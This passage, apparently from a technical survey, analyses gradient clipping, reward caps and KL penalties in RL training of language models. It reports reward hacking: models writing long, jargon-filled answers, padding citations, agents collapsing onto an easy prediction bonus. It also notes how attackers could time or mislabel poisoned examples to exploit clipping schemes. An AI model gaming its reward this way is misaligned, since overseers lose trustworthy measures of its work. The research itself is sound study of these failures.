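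$$9\theta - 1 = 0, \qquad \theta = \tfrac19.$$

If the odd point is poison, clipping has protected the estimate. The attacker could move the point to 10,000, raising the true mean to 1,000, and training would still settle at 1/9. But clipping has removed eight ninths of the point's effect on the result, which is a loss if the point is the only example from a genuine minority. The ten gradients are the same in both cases, so, as with Moya and colleagues' verifier, telling the cases apart requires information from outside the training run.

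If we clip the average gradient instead, the answer is still the true mean, at least when every batch contains all ten points. The average gradient is $\theta - 1$, and clipping shortens it without changing its sign, so the odd point keeps its full influence on the answer, whether or not it is poison.

Adding more points at 10 shows how little the clip does about numbers.

| Points at 10, out of ten | True mean | Clipped result |
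|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 6 | 9.33 |

Per-example clipping here gives a minority of the points little effect, however far away they are, but an attacker who can supply six of the ten points can get nearly the result they want.

### A bias that smaller steps do not remove

The shift from 1 to 1/9 is an instance of a general result. Koloskova and colleagues studied training in which each gradient is a noisy estimate of the true one, with a variance of at most $\sigma^2$. They assumed that the loss is smooth but made no other assumption about the noise. Clipped training then stops improving when the true gradient still has a length of order

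$$\min\left(\sigma, \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\right).$$

Taking smaller steps, training for longer, or averaging over more examples after clipping each one does not remove this bias, but raising the threshold reduces it. The proof that the bias is unavoidable uses a problem with two kinds of data point, like the ten-point example. In that example, $\sigma$ is 3 and the true gradient at 1/9 has a length of 0.89.

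"Unavoidable" here means that for every threshold, there is some problem on which clipped training goes wrong. Symmetric noise is an exception, because the clipped errors on the two sides cancel. Even then, the clipped gradients can fail to point toward the right answer, as in an example that Elesedy and Hutter repeat from earlier work. With one point at −3, one at 3 and a threshold of 1, the clipped gradients cancel everywhere between −2 and 2, so within that range they don't, on average, move the estimate toward the true mean of 0.

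The bias also disappears if the noise has a strict maximum and the threshold is above it. Mukherjee and Liu (2026) prove in *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods* that training then converges with probability 1, even with Gaussian noise added at every step, provided that the steps shrink at a suitable rate. In the ten-point example, the odd point's gradient at the true mean has a length of 9, so the threshold would have to be above 9. The odd point's gradient would then not be clipped at the true mean, so clipping would no longer protect against that point's influence there.

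Nekrasova and colleagues extend the result to convex problems with noise so extreme that its variance can be infinite. They describe the noise by a number $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, with lower values for more extreme noise. The remaining error in the loss is proportional to $1/c^{\alpha-1}$, so at $\alpha = 1.5$ the threshold $c$ has to quadruple to halve the error. No schedule of step sizes fixed in advance avoids this error. In their worst case, the clipped gradients on average push the model away from the solution wherever the model is, so further training makes the result worse.

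A threshold that grows with the length of the run does solve the problem. It should be proportional to the number of steps raised to the power $1/\alpha$, so at an $\alpha$ of 1.5 a run ten times as long needs a threshold 4.6 times as high. Liu (2026), in *On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods*, proves the best possible convergence rates for the final model, which is the one developers use. Many earlier guarantees covered an average over the run instead. *High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods* (2026) finds that truncating gradients before an Adam-type update introduces a bias that likewise falls as a power of the threshold.

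A clipping threshold that works in a short test can fail in a long run. In *Clipped or Unclipped?*, Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict clicks from 12 million records of an online shop. The records came from a system that rarely displayed some items, so those items' records carried weights of up to 12,500 and produced very large gradients. The researchers chose a threshold of 5 on separate validation runs and kept it fixed. At the length of those validation runs, the clipped model's error (measured at the 95th percentile of runs) was 0.63 times the unclipped model's. The ratio rose to 0.79 after 4.2 million samples and 1.89 after 33.6 million. Random noise averages out as training continues, but the bias from clipping remains, so bias dominated the error in the longest runs.

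### Who loses accuracy

The private models that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained lost accuracy mostly on small groups. A model that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images. A model that judged the sentiment of tweets lost more on African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 tweets. Group size was not the only factor. Groups whose data are harder to learn also lost more accuracy, and a model that classified animal species did well on reptiles despite having few pictures of them.

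To separate the effects of clipping and noise, they trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500.

| Training | Accuracy on the digit 8 |
|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Both | 77% |

Each alone lowered accuracy by 4 points and the two together lowered it by 20, so the other 12 points come from their combination. Accuracy on the digit 2, which kept all its examples, fell only from 99% to 98%.

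The gradients help explain the interaction between clipping and noise. With both, the average gradient for 8s still had a length of 110 at the end of training, compared with 11 for the common digits. Clipping to a length of 1 leaves less than 1% of a gradient of length 110, but about 9% of one of length 11. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the sum of their clipped gradients had a length of at most 3, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. A digit with 6,000 images supplied about 28 examples per batch, so the same noise affected it much less.

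A developer who clips examples without adding noise should therefore expect a loss closer to 4 points than to 20, though this comes from one small network. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) attributes more of the harm to clipping, because shrinking some examples' gradients more than others changes the direction of their average. By contrast, *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found in its experiments that a lower clipping threshold can delay the loss of accuracy for small groups, because it reduces the noise needed for a fixed level of privacy. Both findings can be true, since lowering the threshold should help while noise is the main problem and hurt once clipping removes most of what a small group contributes.

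### What the remedies cost

Error feedback saves the part of the gradient that clipping removes and adds it back later. In Elesedy and Hutter's version, the program clips $g + \Delta$ instead of the gradient $g$, where $\Delta$ is the remainder carried forward from earlier clips. They prove that under certain conditions, including a threshold above the size of the average gradient, the remainder stays bounded and the bias averages out to zero. On two standard image datasets, the method matched or beat ordinary training methods.

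In the ten-point example, suppose that $\theta$ is at the true mean of 1, the steps are tiny, and the program visits the points one at a time, starting with the odd one. Its gradient is −9, so the program uses −1 and saves −8. The next four points each have a gradient of 1, but the saved amount outweighs them, and the program again uses −1 each time. The saved amount is then zero, so the last five points contribute 1 each. The ten updates cancel, so $\theta$ stays at the true mean.

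Error feedback restores the full effect of the minority point, but it would do the same for a poisoned one. It still prevents sudden jumps, because no single update exceeds the threshold. Because it removes the limit on how much one example can contribute over time, it suits developers who clip for stability better than those who clip to guard against poisoned data.

Zhang and colleagues adapted error feedback to private training. Their algorithm, DiceSGD, clips the saved error separately before adding it to the update, to limit the sensitivity. It removes the constant bias from clipping at any fixed threshold, and was more accurate than DP-SGD at the same level of privacy in their tests. However, it needs slightly more noise and must store the accumulated error, which has one number for each model parameter. The accumulated error is not itself private, so the privacy guarantee holds only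 if no outsider sees it.

Other methods, such as quantile clipping, adjust the threshold during training. Quantile clipping keeps a fixed share of gradients above the threshold, so developers don't have to guess a value. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (Shulgin and Richtárik, 2024) proves that this still leaves a bias. In the ten-point example, quantile clipping can do worse than a fixed threshold. If the threshold is the median gradient length, it equals $\theta$ whenever $\theta$ is between 0 and 5, because nine of the ten gradients have that length. The odd point then contributes $-\theta$ against $9\theta$ from the others, so $\theta$ moves toward 0. The threshold shrinks with it, and training settles at 0, where the odd point has no effect.

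*Mitigating Disparate Impact* addresses this by setting a minimum for the threshold. With a minimum of 1, the ten-point example returns to 1/9. The paper reports significantly better accuracy on the worst-served class, but the minimum is one more number to choose, and a higher threshold requires more noise.

Shulgin and Richtárik remove the bias completely by clipping a smaller and smaller share of gradients. For noise with bounded variance, the share falls as the inverse cube root of the number of steps, for example from 10% after a thousand steps to 1% after a million. The step size also has to shrink, which slows training. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) shows that such a schedule achieves nearly the best possible convergence rate. But the schedule protects less against outliers as training goes on, so an attacker would do best to have poisoned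 examples appear late.

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) adjusts the clipping limit for each group, so that groups that lose more to clipping contribute more. This directly addresses the unequal effect of clipping, but it requires knowing which group each example belongs to. It also gives an attacker a reason to label poisoned examples as members of the group with the highest limit.

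## Capped rewards and reward hacking

Gradient clipping acts late in a training step, after each example has received its score. A developer can also cap the score, or reward, itself. A fixed cap limits how large a reward can be, but whether the largest rewards are the harmful ones is an open question. Reward caps first became common for a different reason, in programs that learned to play video games.

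### Atari scores clipped to 1

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that predicts the total future reward of each possible action. The reward was the change in the game's score. Because scores vary widely between games, the researchers counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 during training. This limited the size of the errors the network learned from, which made it easier to use one learning rate for all seven games. They warned that the agent could not distinguish large rewards from small ones as a result.

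*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. DQN capped each reward at 1, so the agent maximized the number of rewards instead of their sum. It had no more reason to chase a ghost than to eat a pellet, even when the ghost was worth 64 times as much.

Pop-Art rescales the network's prediction targets instead of clipping rewards. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets $Y$, and trains the network on $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions, converted back into points, stay the same. Without rescaling, doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers. Across 57 games, typical gradient lengths ranged over more than six orders of magnitude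 with raw scores, almost four with clipped scores and less than two with Pop-Art.

The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored more than the agent trained with clipped rewards. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly and advance to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved. The clipped agent scored more in that game in the long run, partly because both agents looked only about a dozen seconds ahead. Overall, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, with a median improvement of 0.4% and a mean improvement of 34%.

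Clipping worked this well partly by luck. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games. Simply removing the clip did not work in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), where agents that learned all the games at once without clipping or rescaling made no progress on at least half of them. Later Atari agents mostly used a third method, which *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls target compression. It shrinks large predictions smoothly, so a bigger reward still counts for more.

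### What a ceiling prevents and what it costs

When training agents on Atari games, the designers wanted high scores, so hiding the size of a reward could only lose information they cared about. A learned reward model's highest scores, however, may be mistakes.

Suppose a reward model scores a good answer 5 and a hack 12, and the reference model produces the good answer 10% of the time and the hack 0.1% of the time. With a KL weight of 1, the best policy multiplies the hack's odds against the good answer by $e^{7}$, so it produces the hack about eleven times as often as the good answer. If the reward is capped at 5, both earn the same reward, and the hack stays a hundred times rarer than the good answer. To set this cap, the developer has to know that scores above 5 are unreliable, but doesn't have to know what the hack is.

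Under the ceiling, the hack and the good answer earn the same reward. Without a KL penalty, nothing holds the two at their original proportions, and the more common one can increase its share, as Moya and colleagues showed for tied answers. A ceiling on each reward also doesn't prevent hacks that collect many small rewards. In another Atari game, Elevator Action, an agent learned to kill the first enemy over and over for small rewards.

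Capping rewards can also create ties that stop the model from learning. If the four answers in a GRPO group score 6, 7, 9 and 12, a cap of 5 gives them all the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) describes the same loss of training signal on problems a model already solves every time. The cap may remove the most useful distinctions, since *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends most on scoring the best answers accurately. But that paper's initial scoring rubrics agreed with a stronger judge only 40% of the time on high-reward answers, against 66% on low-reward ones, so a cap would mostly have discarded unreliable comparisons.

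A ceiling on rewards also changes the objective, as it did in Time Pilot. Suppose one way of answering always earns 5, while another earns 12 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second averages 6, so training favours it. With a ceiling of 5, its average drops to 2.5 and training favours the first. This helps if the answers that earned 12 were hacks, but hurts if they were unusually good.

### Bounded rewards for a chatbot

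*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), is the fullest comparison of bounded rewards in language-model training. They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model picked the better of two answers about 70% of the time. They tuned the training so the proxy reward kept rising, which makes this a severe test.

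With the raw reward, the model learned to write long answers, string together impressive technical terms without much meaning, and stay on topic while ignoring the question. When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, it wrote at length about the Caribbean and never compared the prices.

A fixed ceiling of 5 on the reward reduced the hacking, and lowering a ceiling reduced it further. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. Their preferred method, Preference As Reward, passes the reward through a sigmoid function after subtracting the score of a reference answer:

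$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

The result is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the reward model would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. The table gives results after one pass through the data. The win rate, corrected for length, is how often another language model judged the trained model's answers better than those of the model before reinforcement learning.

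| Reward used in training | Range | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score, out of 10 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.0% | 4.6 | 899 |
| Raw reward | Unlimited | 0.1% | 1.9 | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | Moving band | 0.0% | 1.3 | 3,096 |
| Running mean subtracted, divided by standard deviation | Unlimited | 0.0% | 1.5 | 3,183 |
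| Scaled by running minimum and maximum (min-max) | 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.9 | 1,159 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on reference answers | Limited above | 47.6% | 4.8 | 1,556 |
| Sigmoid, centred on reference answers | 0 to 1 | 70.8% | 5.1 | 1,207 |

The sigmoid scored highest, but its lead over min-max scaling was 3.8 points, not the "at least 5" stated in the abstract. Averaging the weights of five reward models also worked, reaching 60.7% with no limit on the reward.

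Centring the reward on a reference answer's score matters as well as the bound. Without a reference answer, the sigmoid did much worse, probably because some prompts get high scores whatever the answer. The sigmoid turns scores of 4 and 6 into 0.98 and almost 1.00, which are hard to tell apart. Subtracting a reference score of 4 first gives 0.50 and 0.88. One reference answer per prompt was enough. An unbounded version of the centred reward also did much worse, so centring alone doesn't explain the result.

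The sigmoid always gives some extra reward for a higher score. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference tracked the judge's win rate up to a preference of about 0.8 and then stopped being a good guide. A preference of 0.8 is only 1.4 units above the reference answer, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its steepest slope. At 5 units above, it has under 3%. The extra reward for hacking therefore shrinks as the score rises, whereas a hard ceiling would remove it entirely once the score reached the cap. They conclude that the sigmoid delays hacking and gives developers more time to stop training.

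### A limit that moves with the policy

Surprisingly, the clipped reward in the table did no better than the raw one, probably because its ceiling moved. Suppose rewards start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the ceiling, one standard deviation above the mean, is 1. Once training raises the mean to 3, the ceiling is 4, and an answer that would have been capped at 1 at the start can earn 4. If the rewards are normally distributed and the running mean keeps up with them, the ceiling only ever affects the top 16% of answers. A mean taken over the whole run rises more slowly, but the ceiling still reaches about 4.3 if rewards climb steadily from 0 to 5.

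Most of the other results fit this pattern. The reward ceiling of 5 was fixed, and it helped. The sigmoid's limit differs between prompts, but it is fixed for each one because the reference answers come from a frozen model.

Min-max scaling also has moving bounds, but their movement tightens the restraint, so it isn't a true counterexample. Dividing the reward by its range has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL weight by that range. If scores span 20 units, the KL penalty becomes 20 times as strong relative to the reward, and each new record score strengthens it further. Clipping to a moving band doesn't change the penalty's relative weight. Min-max scaling's protection was temporary, since its win rate fell during a second pass through the data while the sigmoid's held up.

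This explanation is an inference from the formulas. Fu and colleagues give a different argument for bounded rewards, based on the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. They argue that very large rewards make the critic's task harder, and that its errors then cause overly aggressive updates. The critic's error was smaller and steadier with the sigmoid. Their theorem adds little support because its bound is loose. It limits the variance of the total reward to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is a million at their discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.999. In theory, the reward's range divided by the KL weight caps drift, but this cap is also too loose to explain much. At their listed KL weight of 0.005, it allows 200 nats even for a reward between 0 and 1.

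The moving band could also have failed because of the critic, whose predictions would have to keep adjusting to a rising target. Retraining with the band frozen at its starting position could separate the two explanations.

Bounding the reward does not by itself keep the critic's predictions within the same bounds. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) trained on rewards of 0 or 1, but an ordinary critic still predicted values outside that range, which made training unstable. Forcing its predictions into the range fixed this.

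### Normalization can undo the bound

Fu and colleagues found a weaker benefit with GRPO, which has no critic. They trained four models on a second dataset of conversations.

| Model | GRPO, raw reward | GRPO, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Stable, mild divergence late in training | Much the same |
| Gemma2-9B | Mild hacking late in training | Much the same |
| Llama3.1-8B | Win rate fell from 68% to 52% | Win rate ended near 62% |
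| Qwen3-4B | Win rate reached about 84% | Win rate reached about 81% |

Only the Llama model clearly benefited, and even there the sigmoid made the hacking less severe but did not stop it. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers and needs no reward model during training, reached about 74% on the same model.

One reason to expect this is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers have sigmoid rewards of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, the same as if the rewards had been 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The sigmoid shrinks the differences between very high scores, and the division restores them. A hard ceiling works better here because answers that reach it get exactly equal rewards, and the division leaves them equal.

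Yu Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how badly a capped reward can fail. Wang trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks. The agents earned a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, plus a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. The bonus looked harmless because it could add up to at most $\lambda = 0.1$ over a whole attempt, one hundredth of the reward for success.

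Early in training, though, all the attempts in a group often fail, and the bonus is then the main difference between them. Leaving aside a small penalty for invalid actions, and writing $s_i$ for attempt $i$'s bonus before scaling, the advantage is

$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}.$$

The $\lambda$ cancels, so shrinking the bonus doesn't reduce its effect. Wang tried $\lambda$ values of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the success rate ended at 1% or less in all three runs. The agents had found situations in which they could predict almost everything without accomplishing anything. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

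That experiment added a bounded bonus to a sound reward, whereas Fu and colleagues bounded a flawed reward. In both cases, a cap on reward limits the update only if no later step scales the reduced values back up.

### Caps while a model is writing

Reward models can also steer a trained model as it generates text, by favouring tokens they score highly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested simple caps on the reward for each token in this setting. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with increasing strength and had GPT-4 compare 300 of its answers with the unsteered model's.

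Without a ceiling, stronger steering raised the reward model's score, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered ones fell below 40%. At the higher strengths, ceilings of 5 and 2 both gave lower scores and better answers. With the ceiling at 2, no hacking appeared at any strength tested. This is probably the cleanest evidence for a fixed ceiling, since nothing is trained and there is no critic to stabilize.

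With the first steering method, the ceiling removed none of the gain from steering (the average score was 3.26 without a ceiling and 3.29 with one). With the second, it removed nearly all of the gain. The average score was 2.95 with no steering, 3.10 with steering, and 2.96 with steering and a ceiling. The same reward model that steered the answers produced these scores, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer.

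One of their theorems suggests that ties in reward are not always harmful. Suppose rewards can range from 0 to $B$, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. If the developer knows what users want, the best choice is to give $B$ to every output above a quality threshold and 0 to every output below it. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With a KL weight of 1, using those values as rewards raises the neutral answer's probability to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

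In practice, a sigmoid replaces the sharp threshold, because a tiny change in score could otherwise flip the reward. The sigmoid scored higher than a plain ceiling with both steering methods. But the theorem assumes that the learned reward is the user's true preference. A hack that the reward model scores above the threshold earns the full $B$, just as a good answer does.

### Rewards of 0 or 1

Many reasoning models already train on a reward of exactly this form, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes. Models can still hack a bounded reward, as they did in Moya and colleagues' digit task. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) collects other recent examples, such as judge models that accept stray symbols or a generic opening line of reasoning, and answer checkers that reward correct results reached through invalid reasoning.

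A cap on reward helps when a hack would otherwise score higher than a good answer. A binary verifier already prevents this by giving both a reward of 1. Lowering the maximum reward to 0.5 would change nothing under GRPO, because normalizing rewards within each group would restore the difference between passing and failing answers.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the damage from reward hacking in a setting where a program can check both a decision and the reasons for it. The experimenters built seven faulty verifiers, each with an error at one stage of the scoring, and compared training on them with training on the exact reward. One verifier judged whether an answer gave sufficient support, and the model trained on it learned to pad its answers with extra citations. This lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment, though not always by a statistically significant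 amount, and a standard measure of overall accuracy did not reveal the drop. When the verifier checked only the final decision, the model reached the maximum reward within a few steps and had almost nothing left to learn from it.

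## Limits on total drift from a reference model

Capping the reward or the size of each update still lets a policy move far from where it started. Suppose a cap really did hold every token's probability ratio to 1.2 per update. After 13 updates in the same direction, the total ratio could be $1.2^{13}$, or 10.7, and after 28 it could pass 148.

KL can build up even faster, because for small changes it grows with the square of the distance moved. Ten equal steps in one direction produce about 100 times the KL of one step. *LoGRA* (2026) gives each update a KL budget, which falls from 0.0002 to 0.00002 nats over 300 updates. These budgets add up to only 0.033 nats, but if every update used its full budget to shift a bell curve in the same direction, the curve would end up about 9 nats from its starting point. Real updates partly cancel, but perhaps not by much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model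 Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that when language models were trained without a KL penalty, KL from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the updates had gone in random directions, it would have grown in proportion to the number of steps.

A limit on total drift therefore has to measure from a fixed point.

### When the reference moves

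Some developers move the reference on purpose. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, describe two ways to do this. A hard update copies the current policy into the reference every few hundred steps, and a soft update blends the policy's parameters into the reference with weight $\alpha$ at every step.

The cost is easy to calculate from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If that policy becomes the new reference and training repeats with the same rewards, then after $k$ rounds

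$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

As Ackermann and colleagues point out, this is the policy that a single round with a weight of $\beta/k$ would favour. In the three-word example, with $\beta$ at 0.2 and a reward of 1 for "maybe", the first round raises the probability of "maybe" from 1% to 60%, and the second raises it to 99.6%. A developer who looked only at the current penalty in the second round would see a drift of 0.48 nats, although the total drift from the original model was 4.56 nats. The penalty also no longer pulls the model back towards any good behaviour of the original that the reward ignores.

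Gorbatovski and colleagues accept this looser tie to the original model because a fixed reference caused a different problem. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, IPO and KTO, which learn from a fixed set of rated answers. Training with these methods often lowers the probability of both the better and the worse answer in a pair, so probability moves to text unlike anything in the data. They suspect that this is hard to reverse because the loss flattens as the policy moves away from the reference, and that resetting the reference restores the curvature. *DARA* (2026), a paper on allocating advertising budgets, reports another problem with a static reference, which is that the model's numerical precision gradually worsened during training.

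On AlpacaEval, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, hard updates raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 18.2% to 27.7%, and soft updates raised IPO's from 14.4% to 29.5%. KTO gained about two points at most. At the same KL from the original model, policies trained with moving references scored higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, so KL alone was a poor predictor of damage.

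But the reference has to lag behind the model being trained. On a summarization task, a judge preferred ordinary DPO to the version with $\alpha$ at 0.8 by 75.4% to 19.0%. Hard updates every 64 steps also lost to ordinary DPO, by 59.6% to 30.4%, while updates every 512 steps beat it by 47.4% to 42.0%. Ackermann and colleagues saw much less benefit for DPO on summarization, with changes between −1.4 and +1.8 points across four models.

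### Penalties, stopping rules and constraints

To limit drift from a fixed reference model, a developer can use a constant penalty, tune the penalty to reach a target KL divergence, stop training when KL reaches a threshold, or build a constraint into the policy itself. Several studies compare two of these methods, but none seems to compare all four on the same task.

Gao and colleagues did the most careful work on where to stop. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of human judgment and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then trained policies on the proxies. The gold reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, a pattern they call overoptimization. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold reward closely followed

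$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The constants depend on the size of the proxy model and how much data it learned from, so a developer needs some gold ratings to locate the peak. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, which suggests that a threshold might carry over from a small policy to a larger one. It does not carry over between methods. Picking the best of 60,000 samples costs only 10 nats, and reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement.

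Gao and colleagues then varied the weight of a fixed KL penalty. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the weight, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, but this only widened the gap between proxy and gold. If the gold result holds generally, a developer loses nothing by replacing the penalty with a stopping rule, and gets a number that an auditor can check. Gao and colleagues warn, however, that the result may be sensitive to their settings. Lambert, by contrast, says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but needs more training steps. I would trust Gao and colleagues' measurement more, at least for fixed penalties.

 

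Later work, including Ackermann and colleagues' resets, shows that how a policy moves away from the reference model matters as well as how far it moves. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that estimates which outputs resemble the reward model's training data. That method kept improving at KL distances where the penalized policies had already begun to overoptimize. A reward model evidently stays reliable further from the starting policy in some directions than in others, so any single KL threshold will be too strict in some directions and too lax in others.

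Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, moved the constraint from KL to the reward. Their baseline maximized a weighted sum of two proxy rewards while an adjustable penalty held KL near a threshold. Their best method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each proxy reward to reach a set value, beyond which higher proxy scores had coincided with lower quality in earlier runs. This method beat the baseline and held up better when training ran three times as long.

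The levels have to be right, though. Setting them 10% too low made quality plateau early, and setting them 10% too high let the policy overoptimize. Finding the right levels took ten training runs, or one longer run with regular quality checks. The experiment was small, with GPT-2 writing lines of dialogue and other automatic metrics standing in for human judgment. It suggests that a cap works better when someone has measured the point at which the capped quantity becomes harmful, which fits the accountability argument for hard caps.

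### What GRPO's KL term penalizes

A penalty limits drift only if its gradient pushes against drift. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the version most common in reasoning models follows the wrong gradient. For a sampled token, GRPO estimates KL as $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$, where $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. This estimate is correct on average, but GRPO differentiates it one token at a time, ignoring that changing the policy also changes which tokens it samples. As a result, GRPO weights $\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta$ by $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ instead of the correct $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the table, a positive weight pushes the token's probability down.

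| Reference and current probability | Correct weight | GRPO's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5% | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 1%, 60% | 4.09 | 0.98 |
| One in a million, 60% | 13.3 | 1.00 |
| 60%, 1% | −4.09 | −59 |

GRPO's push against a token that has become too common never exceeds 1, however rare the token was under the reference. For fresh samples, the average push is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, which gives much weaker protection against rare harms. Suppose the reference produces a one-token answer once in a million times, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the answer's optimal probability is below 0.015% under the correct penalty but about 80% under the swapped one.

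Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics with four versions of the penalty. GRPO's version was stable, but subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward produced models that did better on mathematics and unrelated science questions. This method gives the correct gradient. Differentiating the plain log ratio directly gives a gradient that averages to zero, so it adds noise without limiting drift, and some of those runs became unstable. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a correction to GRPO's estimate that makes the gradient unbiased. DeepSeek was concerned about the problem in the last row of the table, where huge weights on tokens that have become rare destabilize training.

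### Current recipes

Developers who train on human preferences still mostly penalize drift. Lambert describes KL divergence from a reference policy as the most popular control in such training as of 2026. The penalty is often weak. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Anthropic used a weight of 0.001 and found that the penalty had no significant effect.

Many developers have dropped the penalty term when training reasoning models. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without it, and Kimi among those that kept it for stability. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) routinely sets its weight to zero. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common weight when the term is kept. With rewards of 0 or 1, even a correctly implemented penalty of that size lets an output become $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion)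 times as likely, so it rules out almost nothing.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) agrees that a fixed reference can hold training back, but warns that unconstrained training often produces incoherent text. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that without the penalty for drift, nothing in the objective refers to the original model, which leaves the model being trained vulnerable to forgetting.

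Reinforcement learning may limit forgetting by itself. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original model. Across their runs, KL measured on the new task predicted the loss of old skills with an $R^2$ of 0.96. That makes KL worth monitoring even in a run with no KL penalty. But forgetting is a broad loss of ability, and a rare dangerous output could become common without much forgetting.

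### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit also leaves the faulty reward in place. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a policy confined to a smaller region still maximizes the same wrong objective. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the reference model, without being any more useful than it.

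The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding a level $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$, so extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare. Suppose the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the reference model.

Choose a high level $t$, and let $p_t$ be the reference model's probability of producing an output with a proxy reward above $t$. Now build a new policy that produces such outputs with probability $c/t$, for some constant $c$, and scales everything else down to fit. Each of these outputs earns more than $t$, so together they add more than $c$ to the average reward, however high $t$ is. For large $t$, the cost in KL is at most about

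$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{p_t}.$$

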